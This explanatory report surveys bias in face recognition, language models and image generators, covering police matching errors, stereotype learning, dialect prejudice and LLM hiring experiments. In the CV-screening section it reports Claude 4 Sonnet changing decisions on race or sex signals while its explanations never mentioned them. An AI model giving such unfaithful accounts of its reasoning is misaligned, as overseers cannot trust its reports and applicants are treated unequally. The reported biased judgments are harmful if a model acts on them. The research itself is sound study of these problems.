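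The researchers built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden), all with a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They assigned sex from names, titles and appearance, using only the two categories that the products offered. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

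The table below shows the products' error rates in spring 2017. The last column is calculated by applying each group's error rate to Adience's mix of people.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone | Everyone, with Adience's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
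| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 6.6% |

On a test set with Adience's mix of sexes and skin types, the overall error would fall by nearly half for IBM and Face++ and by more than half for Microsoft, even though each product's accuracy for each group would be unchanged. Even on the balanced set, results had to be broken down by both sex and skin type. Face++, for example, misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men.

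Benchmarks could also hide failures by leaving out faces that software had trouble detecting. Many large face collections were built by running a face detection program on photographs from the web. Any face the program missed never entered the benchmark, so later tests could not count it as an error. Buolamwini and Gebru also note that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a leading benchmark, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One recognition system had a reported accuracy of 97.35% on it, with no breakdown by race or sex.

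The audit showed that the gap existed but not what caused it, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. The gap might have come from poorer-quality African portraits, so the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. That subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so perfect scores for them are weak evidence. The researchers suggest that the cause might be face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data, rather than skin colour itself. Later versions of all three products had much smaller gaps.

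### Identifying a person is a different task

*Gender Shades* measured errors in classifying people's sex from their faces. Its error rates can't be applied to police searches, which try to identify a person. Amazon stressed this difference when a follow-up audit covered its own product.

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. Verification compares a face with one photograph, such as the one in a passport, while a search compares it with a whole database. A false negative is a missed match, and a false positive is a match between two different people. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold, and raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

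A false negative may only mean that someone has to try again to unlock a phone, but a false positive in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches as of March 2026.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from companies around the world. In 2019 it used 18.27 million photographs to look for differences between groups. NIST reported as its main result that gaps in false positives were much larger than gaps in false negatives, and that the false-positive gaps existed in many of the algorithms but not all.

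False negatives and false positives tend to have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (results updated March 2025) attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. They can arise when a group was under-represented in the training data, because the algorithm then scores different members of that group as too similar. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research that fits this explanation, in which algorithms from Western and Asian countries each did better on their own populations. NIST presents under-representation as a possible cause and doesn't estimate how much of the gap it explains.

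The best face recognition algorithms are now extremely accurate in good conditions. NIST's Patrick Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people, and the ten algorithms he tried could pick him out from later photographs, including one in full profile (Grother 2026, *Face Recognition*). But false positive rates still differ greatly between demographic groups. One algorithm, from Innovatrics, wrongly matched pairs of young men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs from Ghana about once in 1,550. In a search test, Grother highlighted a false positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. These are individual examples, not averages, because results vary widely from one algorithm to another.

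### What British police systems get wrong

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the version of the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). Its scientists searched for 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs divided equally by sex and between Asian, Black and white people.

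With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches, and the rate was almost the same for every group. The gaps appeared when the volunteer was not in the database, so the correct answer was "no match". The last five columns show how often these searches returned someone anyway.

| Threshold | Right person found | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black men | Black women |
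|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly all the false positives among Black people involved women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the algorithm missed 13% of the Black people, 9% of the white people and 2% of the Asian people who were in the database. A single figure for the system's bias therefore means little without the threshold.

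The person at risk is usually somebody in the database who looks similar to the person in the photograph that police are searching with. The laboratory calculated who would be the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for people in proportion to recent arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates. White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. The real database is not balanced like the test one, so the real shares will differ.

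The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that police run around 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million images. It doesn't give the threshold police use, but it states that at their setting the algorithm finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police have been using thresholds at which the gaps are large. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match, but the laboratory didn't test how many mistakes they catch.

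The software was also out of date. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory tested the new algorithm on the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), and found a range of thresholds at which it made no errors for any group. Gaps appeared at much stricter settings, where it found 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, unlike many security camera images, so police shouldn't expect a perfect record. Still, the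 result shows that large gaps in false positives are avoidable.

Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, is harder to assess because false alerts are rare. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of the same volunteers walking through London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some police forces have used, only three volunteers set off false alerts. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but with so few people the test could hardly have detected one. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant and Black women had the highest rate. The scientists expected a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000 people to produce a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance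 suggests.

Essex Police (2026), which uses the Corsight system, concluded that neither this test nor one by Cambridge University showed disproportionate false identification. That conclusion is reasonable for the results at 55 but not for those at 50.

The Cambridge researchers found a different disparity when they sent nearly 200 volunteers past the force's cameras. The system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, as Vibe 107.6 reported in *Essex police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. It correctly identified men more often than women and, Computer Weekly reported, Black people significantly more often than others. This greater accuracy means that a Black person on a watchlist is more likely to be stopped than a white person on the same list. Essex paused its use of the cameras after the study, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition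 camera use after study finds racial bias*, and the force now believes that an algorithm update has corrected the problem.

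## How web text and images teach models stereotypes

A group can appear often in the training data but mostly in certain roles. Women are not scarce in web text, but if writers mention them more often as nurses than as engineers, a model trained on the text will link women with nursing. This can happen even if every label is correct and every sentence in the data is true.

### What predicting the next word teaches

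In pretraining, a language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a higher probability means a lower loss. Suppose that in the training data, "the nurse picked up" is followed by "her" 90% of the time and by "his" 10% of the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives "her" 90% and "his" 10% has an average loss of 0.33, the lowest possible. Because training reduces the loss, it moves a model that treats the two words alike towards the proportions in the text.

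To measure how closely two words go together, researchers often use pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the chance that a randomly chosen passage contains word a, and P(a, b) is the chance it contains both a and b. If the two words appeared independently, P(a, b) would equal P(a) × P(b), and the PMI would be 0. The PMI is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative when they appear together less often.

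Take an invented collection of a million passages. "Nurse" appears in 1,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000. "Nurse" and "she" share 400 passages, while "nurse" and "he" share 100. With logarithms to base 2:

PMI(nurse, she) = log₂[0.0004 / (0.001 × 0.1)] = log₂ 4 = 2

PMI(nurse, he) = log₂[0.0001 / (0.001 × 0.2)] = log₂ 0.5 = −1

"Nurse" appears with "she" four times as often as chance would predict, and with "he" half as often as predicted. The raw counts understate the difference because "he" is twice as common as "she" in the collection overall. But PMI does not account for meaning, so an article complaining that people assume nurses are women links the two words just as a sexist joke does.

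Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, studied this kind of learning in isolation by training a very small model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They then split the model's internal activity into separate features and looked for those that responded to 665 short prompts such as "His wife". The clearest features concerned gender and kinship, themes the model must have learned from the novels because it had no other source. But Mahran and Simbeck chose the novels for their themes and wrote the prompts to find them. Nor does a feature that responds to mentions of wives show, by itself, that the model learned a stereotype about them.

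### When the associations appear

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when a bias arose. The developers of the OLMo 2 and Pythia model families also released checkpoints, copies saved at intervals during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from these and related models. Some of the models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and 25 differed only in their training data.

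The main tests were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two benchmarks made of paired sentences. One pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" people in one sentence and "diligent" people in the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% should mean no overall leaning.

The CrowS-Pairs score of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters, rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, and changed little afterwards. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score was 46% before training, 56% after 10,000 steps and 58% after 20,000. The model's general language ability improved over the same period.

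That timing fits the idea that stereotypes arrive along with the rest of the language, but it is weak evidence, since many things rise quickly early in training and then level off. The team therefore also compared individual sentence pairs with the training text. For each pair, they calculated how much more closely the group went with the stereotyped word than with the alternative:

ΔPMI = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, alternative word)

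The team counted two words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. At the start of training, ΔPMI had no relation to the models' choices. From step 2,000 onwards, the models leaned more towards the stereotype in pairs with a higher ΔPMI. This held for both model families, and after the team adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. The result is still a correlation, since a well-known stereotype will influence text in many ways besides putting two words near each other, and the models could be learning from any of these.

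### What later training and different data change

Post-training left these preferences largely intact. Yahia and colleagues tested three families of small models by adding random noise to the word naming the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for one sentence over the other. They then restored the original internal activity at a single point each time and measured how much of the preference returned. The same points mattered before and after post-training. Copying activity from a pretrained model into its post-trained version restored about as much of the preference as using the post-trained version's own activity.

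The strength of the preferences did shift a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. These figures come from the probabilities that models assign to sentences. A chatbot could still have learned to answer questions about the same groups carefully.

Researchers trained a new model on each of the 25 data recipes, which allowed a direct test of whether leaving out the worst text reduces stereotyping. The results were uneven. Removing text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing collections had no consistent effect either. A model trained on 75% from one web collection and 25% from another scored 63.5% on StereoSet, while models trained on each collection alone scored 61.9% and 61.0%. Keeping only the top tenth of documents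 by "quality" raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

Some of this is probably noise. Ten models that differed only in their seeds had CrowS-Pairs scores up to 3.9 points apart, about as far as any of these changes in data moved the overall score. On stereotypes about physical appearance, the ten models were up to 19.4 points apart, but only 72 pairs test for those stereotypes, so that gap is 14 pairs. Every model with a source removed scored higher on physical appearance than the model trained on the full collection, but this could be because that one model scored low by chance.

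The evidence from Reddit and the other sources suggests that a stereotype is spread across so many sources that removing one makes little difference. This is consistent with the idea that models learn stereotypes from co-occurrence.

### What stereotype benchmarks miss

Before training began, the smallest OLMo 2 model scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion, although an untrained model has learned no stereotypes and should score 50% in every category. The sentences in each pair differ in length and wording as well as in meaning, which may explain these differences. By step 20,000 the religion score had risen to 41%, which would still count as a leaning against stereotypes. The change in a score during training is therefore more informative than its level.

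The models were also small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments on seeds and recipes used models with a billion or fewer. Outsiders don't have the checkpoints or training data for leading developers' far larger models, so they can't check whether those models also acquire most of their bias in the first 7% of pretraining.

A third benchmark, BBQ, uses questions instead of sentence comparisons. In one example, a janitor and a scientist discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the question is who failed classes in high school. Unless the text gives the answer, the right response is that nobody can tell. Early checkpoints were useless on this test because they tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question.

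Recent models rarely answer wrongly when the text leaves the answer open. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-120B, which got only 0.2% to 2.3% of these ambiguous questions wrong. Between 48% and 83% of those mistakes matched the stereotype. Each question has two wrong answers, one of them stereotyped, so unbiased mistakes would match the stereotype half the time, and only the upper end of that range indicates bias. The models did much worse when the text contained the answer, getting 7% to 29% of those questions wrong, mostly by replying that nobody could tell. A good score on BBQ may therefore reflect a useful habit of caution rather than an absence of stereotypes.

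### Who appears with which captions

Models that work with images learn from pictures and their captions, so a person's group is often visible in the picture while the caption describes only the scene. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The pictures come with no record of who is in them, so until recently researchers could count the people in only small parts of the collection.

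In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the 90.7% of the collection that they could still download. A detection program found the people, and the team kept the 199.9 million who were large enough in the picture to judge. Three vision-language models labelled the apparent gender of a sample of three million people. The team then trained a classifier, mainly on cases where all three models agreed, and used it to label everyone else. They used a similar method for seven categories of race and ethnicity, starting from pictures whose captions contained related terms, such as the names of countries.

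Two people then checked 648 pictures. The classifier never labelled as a man anyone they considered a woman, or the reverse. On race, its labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other's (0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But even the two people agreed only moderately, and the labels record how people look to others, which may differ from how they describe themselves.

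Men made up about 42% of the people and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% appeared white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not assign any race to more than half of the people.

The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the whole collection.

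| Group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative changes, so people who looked Middle Eastern had about three times their usual share. A caption describes the whole picture, so a crime word in it could refer to a victim, a police officer or an actor in a thriller. The counts don't distinguish between these cases, but a model trained on the image-caption pairs gets no extra information to tell them apart.

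Girrbach and colleagues also used PMI to find the topics most closely tied to each group. Those for Middle Eastern men included weapons and the military, while those for white people included general topics such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers. This suggests that white people are the default in the collection. If most pictures of ordinary life show white people, other groups will be tied more closely to specific topics.

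### How well the data predicts the models' gender bias

With the labels in place, the team could compare the data directly with models trained on it. They used more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured whether CLIP matched the word more closely with pictures of women or of men. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, they requested "A picture of a sailor" and so on until they had up to 100 clear pictures for each word, and counted the women. Finally they fitted a straight line:

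model's bias = α + β × bias in the data

R² measures the fit: it is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. It was between 0.57 and 0.71 for CLIP, depending on which photographs the team used to test the model, and about 0.64 for Stable Diffusion. The researchers mean these R² values when they write that the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias.

R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever the line's slope, so the 60–70% figure is not the share of the bias that came from the data. A model that doubled every imbalance in its data would have an R² of 1, so a model's outputs could be more biased than its data even when R² is high. The unexplained variation may also come from the data. A model could learn to associate "sailor" with men from other words that often appear near it, even if few of the pictures captioned "sailor" show people.

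The result is also a correlation, because the team analysed finished models and did not retrain them on altered sets of pictures. Whatever makes photographs of sailors mostly male probably also affects the wording of their captions, and the model could have learned from either. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of a much larger collection, LAION-5B, where Girrbach and colleagues assumed the proportions were similar. Even so, a relationship this close across thousands of words would be hard to explain if the data played no part.

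The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few pictures paired a given word with people who were not white. A word with a few hundred usable pictures might have only a handful showing South Asian people, and a proportion based on so few is mostly chance. The researchers suggest training models on rebalanced collections, which would provide enough examples and directly test whether the image data causes the bias. For now, the best evidence linking image data to model bias concerns gender, although the crime-word counts suggest that race may matter just as much.

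### Stereotypes that appear only in response to dialect

A model may describe a group politely when asked about it and still judge members of the group harshly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this with a method from linguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standardised American English and asked what the writers were like, without mentioning race. Some of the texts were translations of each other. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the first dialect and "feel too real" in the second.

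The researchers compared the answers with the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933 and recorded which adjectives Americans associated with ethnic groups. The models' adjectives for speakers of the dialect were closest to the 1933 results and more negative than any recorded in the human studies. For three of the older models, the top five included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The answers were much more favourable when the question explicitly named African Americans. This contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been through post-training with human ratings. Their leading adjectives were all positive when the question named the group and all negative when only the dialect revealed it.

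The dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical cases. Models tended to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, rather than jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. They also chose the death penalty more often for a murder defendant whose statement was in the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

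Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human ratings hid the racism without removing it. This fits how post-training works, because raters can easily mark down an insulting answer about Black people but rarely see the same question asked about two versions of a tweet, so they have little chance to notice that the answers differ. The reward models that Mire and colleagues studied would not have helped, because they were worse at judging answers in the dialect. A shortage of data may also contribute. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, so models have few examples of its ordinary use to offset what other people write about its speakers.

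Newer models still show the covert half of this pattern. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. All three gave the tweets in the dialect lower scores for good traits and higher scores for bad ones. Many of the differences were small when the models rated each tweet separately. The largest were for how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated a tweet was, which may partly reflect the models' views of formal writing rather than of people. The gaps generally grew when a model saw both versions together, which is the kind of comparison an employer requests by asking a model to rank applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the gaps were about 50% larger on average.

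It is harder to say whether the explicit half has changed. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse, which they present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier study. But that study named African Americans rather than the dialect, and a model can describe a group favorably while rating a text lower when it carries a dialect label. The effect also depended on the set-up, since the label reduced the bias when DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets separately. All three models date from 2024, so the results can't show how the latest ones behave.

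### Matched CVs

Tests with CVs are closer to the explicit case, because a name can signal race and sex fairly openly. They adapt the method that Bertrand and Mullainathan used on employers. Kline, Rose and Walters ran a similar experiment at 108 large American companies, published in 2022, and found that applicants with distinctively white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back than applicants to the same employer with distinctively Black names.

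In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this design with 14 language models. They gave each model a real job posting and an invented candidate, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows the gap in "yes" answers, in percentage points, for some of the models. The gap is positive when white or male names got "yes" more often, and negative when Black or female names did.

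| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 was the only model to significantly favour white or male names. Most of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that early post-training left the bias of the web text in place, that later versions overcorrected, and that the newest are approaching neutrality. They add that a preference for Black or female names also treats applicants unequally.

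The overcorrection explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single model from 2023 and doesn't fit the results of other tests that included GPT-3.5. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, on real application materials with the names changed. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an OpenAI model scored about 361,000 invented CVs. It gave women higher scores than men but Black men lower scores than white men. The advantage of Black women nearly cancelled the disadvantage of Black men, so an average for all Black applicants would have hidden most of both effects.

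### Why the CV tests disagree

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates on average, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. Differences between ethnic groups were much less consistent.

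However, the CVs differed in wording as well as names, with words like "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the researchers changed the names and the wording separately, and told the models to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, three of them with the ordinary recruiter. Much of the overall gap therefore depends on how models respond to certain adjectives. That matters for real applicants if men and women tend to describe themselves differently, but it isn't the same as a penalty for being a woman.

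Even so, names alone led to higher salary estimates for men in some of the models, including DeepSeek, whereas the DeepSeek model that Gao and colleagues tested was more willing to interview women. The two teams may have used different versions, or the two questions may draw on different parts of training. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of real pay, and the training text contains plenty of evidence that men earn more. Deciding whether to interview a named applicant looks much more like a test for discrimination, which developers have had good reason to prepare for in post-training. Keita and colleagues agree that the choice of output may explain why studies conflict, but they did not test this.

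Context matters too. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and found almost no gap when the prompt was short. They then added the name, location and culture of a real company, taken from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black over white applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, and came back with an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over four differently worded instructions not to discriminate, the gaps reached 12 points, and with particular combinations of model, context and instruction they reached 15. Whenever the added context brought out a bias, it favoured Black or female applicants. (Marks works at Anthropic, which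 makes Claude.)

A strict limit may bring out a bias because a model that accepts nearly everyone can't treat applicants very differently. The preference for Black applicants is harder to explain. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's statements about diversity caused it, but the preference stayed about the same size when they deleted those statements. Nobody has traced it to particular training data, and it is contrary to what the crime-word counts in LAION-400M or the dialect experiments would suggest. Post-training is the obvious candidate, but developers publish too little about it for outsiders to check.

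Results also depend on what is compared. Most tests compare one name with another, but *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same CVs with and without names. One Gemini model marked an underqualified applicant down for having either a man's or a woman's name, while a Claude model marked a well-qualified one up for either. Comparing men's names with women's would have shown little in either case. Progress on one kind of bias also may not carry over to others. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) followed 12 model versions and found that they got better at matching people to jobs while implicit biases persisted.

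A test on one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how an employer's own system will behave. Removing names would not be enough to remove bias, as Isley and colleagues' redacted applications showed. Karvonen and Marks found the same with language models, which favoured applicants from historically Black colleges when the CVs had no names. Reading the models' explanations doesn't help much either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the signals of race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

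## How models and their use make bias stronger

A model's outputs can be more unequal than the data it learned from. Researchers call this bias amplification and measure it by subtraction:

bias amplification = disparity in the model's outputs − disparity in the training data

The result is positive if the model widened the gap and negative if it narrowed it. The gap can also widen after release, when people act on the model's outputs and their actions become new data.

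### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates an imbalance

Suppose women appear in 67% of a collection's pictures of cooking and men in 33%, and a classifier must name the cook's sex with no other clue. If it answers "woman" at random 67% of the time, its answers match the proportions in the data, but it is wrong in 44% of cases (0.67 × 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.67). If it always answers "woman", it is wrong in 33%. Training that minimises errors therefore favours the second rule, so women make up 67% of the cooks in the data but 100% in the classifier's answers.

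Real pictures usually offer more clues. If the cook's sex were obvious in half of them and impossible to see in the rest, the classifier would label the first half correctly and answer "woman" for all the others. It would then answer "woman" for 83.5% of the pictures (half of 67% plus half of 100%). A classifier relies more on the association when the evidence in the picture is weaker.

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure bias amplification in models that predict several connected things about a picture, such as an activity and who is doing it. Women's share of the cooking pictures rose from 67% in the training data to 84% in the model's descriptions of new pictures. The average shift towards the majority sex was much smaller, at 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects in a second model. It was larger (7.2 and 8.1 points)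 where one sex appeared in more than 70% of the training pictures. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, so cooking is not typical. The activities model was right only about 24% of the time on the standard test, so it must often have had little evidence for its predictions.

A language model can reproduce the bias in its training data or amplify it, depending on how the software picks words. Suppose a model has learned from its data to give "her" a 90% probability and "his" 10% after "the nurse picked up". If the software draws the next word at random in those proportions, the output matches the data, but if it always takes the most likely word, it writes "her" every time.

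Amplification also has an exact relation to the error rates in a bias audit. Wang and colleagues derive it for the software that marks Californian science tests, where the disparity is the gap between English learners and other pupils in how often they get the top mark:

amplification = (others wrongly given the top mark − learners wrongly given it) + (learners wrongly denied it − others wrongly denied it)

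Each term is a percentage of all the answers from that group. In an invented example, 20% of the other pupils' answers deserve the top mark. The software wrongly gives it to 2% and wrongly denies it to 2%, so their rate stays at 20%. Of the learners' answers, 10% deserve the top mark, but the software wrongly gives it to 1% and wrongly denies it to 3%, so their rate falls to 8%. The gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 12. On each of five real test questions, the software widened the gap by a small amount, between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

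### Prompts that do not match the captions

For image generators, the subtraction is harder to do fairly, because someone has to decide which training pictures to compare with the outputs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures for each of four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared women's share of the generated pictures, G, with their share of the training pictures, T, both in per cent:

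amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated pictures, which gives 15 percentage points of amplification. However, many training captions stated the person's sex, while the prompts did not. Among training pictures whose captions left it out, women also made up only 10% of engineers, so the model did not amplify the bias in those pictures.

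The difference arises because people tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that specified the sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A model trained on such captions learns that a "mechanic" with no further description is usually a man. A caption may also use "president" for the head of a business association, while the generator interpreted the word alone as a head of state. The table shows how the average amplification fell as the team chose training captions more like the prompts.

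| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention the person's sex | 8.66 |
| The captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| The most similar captions, without any that mention sex | 4.35 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification came from how the training data and the generated pictures were compared. The averages leave out occupations that leaned towards one sex in the data and the other in the pictures.

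Someone who types a short prompt gets nine men for every woman, whether the cause is the model or the way people write captions. The distinction matters more to a developer, who needs to know where to look for the fault.

Whether a model appears to amplify bias can depend on the measure used. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, applied four measures of racial bias to BLIP, a program that writes captions for pictures. Two gave positive scores, one gave a negative score and one gave a score indistinguishable from zero. The measure they had designed themselves gave by far the highest score. They had a sound reason to design it, however, because many older measures can't separate two kinds of error. A program that wrongly writes "a woman is holding a knife" may have predicted the knife from the woman or the woman from the knife. The first error calls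 for more training pictures of women with other objects, and the second for more pictures of men with knives.

### How depth and settings change an image generator's bias

Some amplification remains even when a model generates images without prompts, so mismatched prompts cannot explain all of it. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models to produce faces without any text. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 41.7% of the people are men. A model with two processing blocks in its encoder produced 40.3% men. The share fell with every added block, to 37.2% with four and 28.9% with six. An enlarged two-block model produced 40.9% men, so size alone did not cause the drop.

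Hakemi and colleagues explain this by comparing a diffusion model to a vote among similar training examples. If only the three nearest examples vote, a rare kind of face can win, but if three hundred vote, the most common kind nearly always does. Deeper models represent pictures more abstractly, which in this account lets more examples vote. The bias went against men here only because CelebA has fewer of them. The experiment used research models, so it doesn't establish how much depth contributes to bias in commercial generators.

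A finished model's bias also depends on how people run it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the settings of trained diffusion models without retraining them. One setting, the guidance scale w, controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. At each step the model predicts how to clean up the picture, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software combines the two:

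guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

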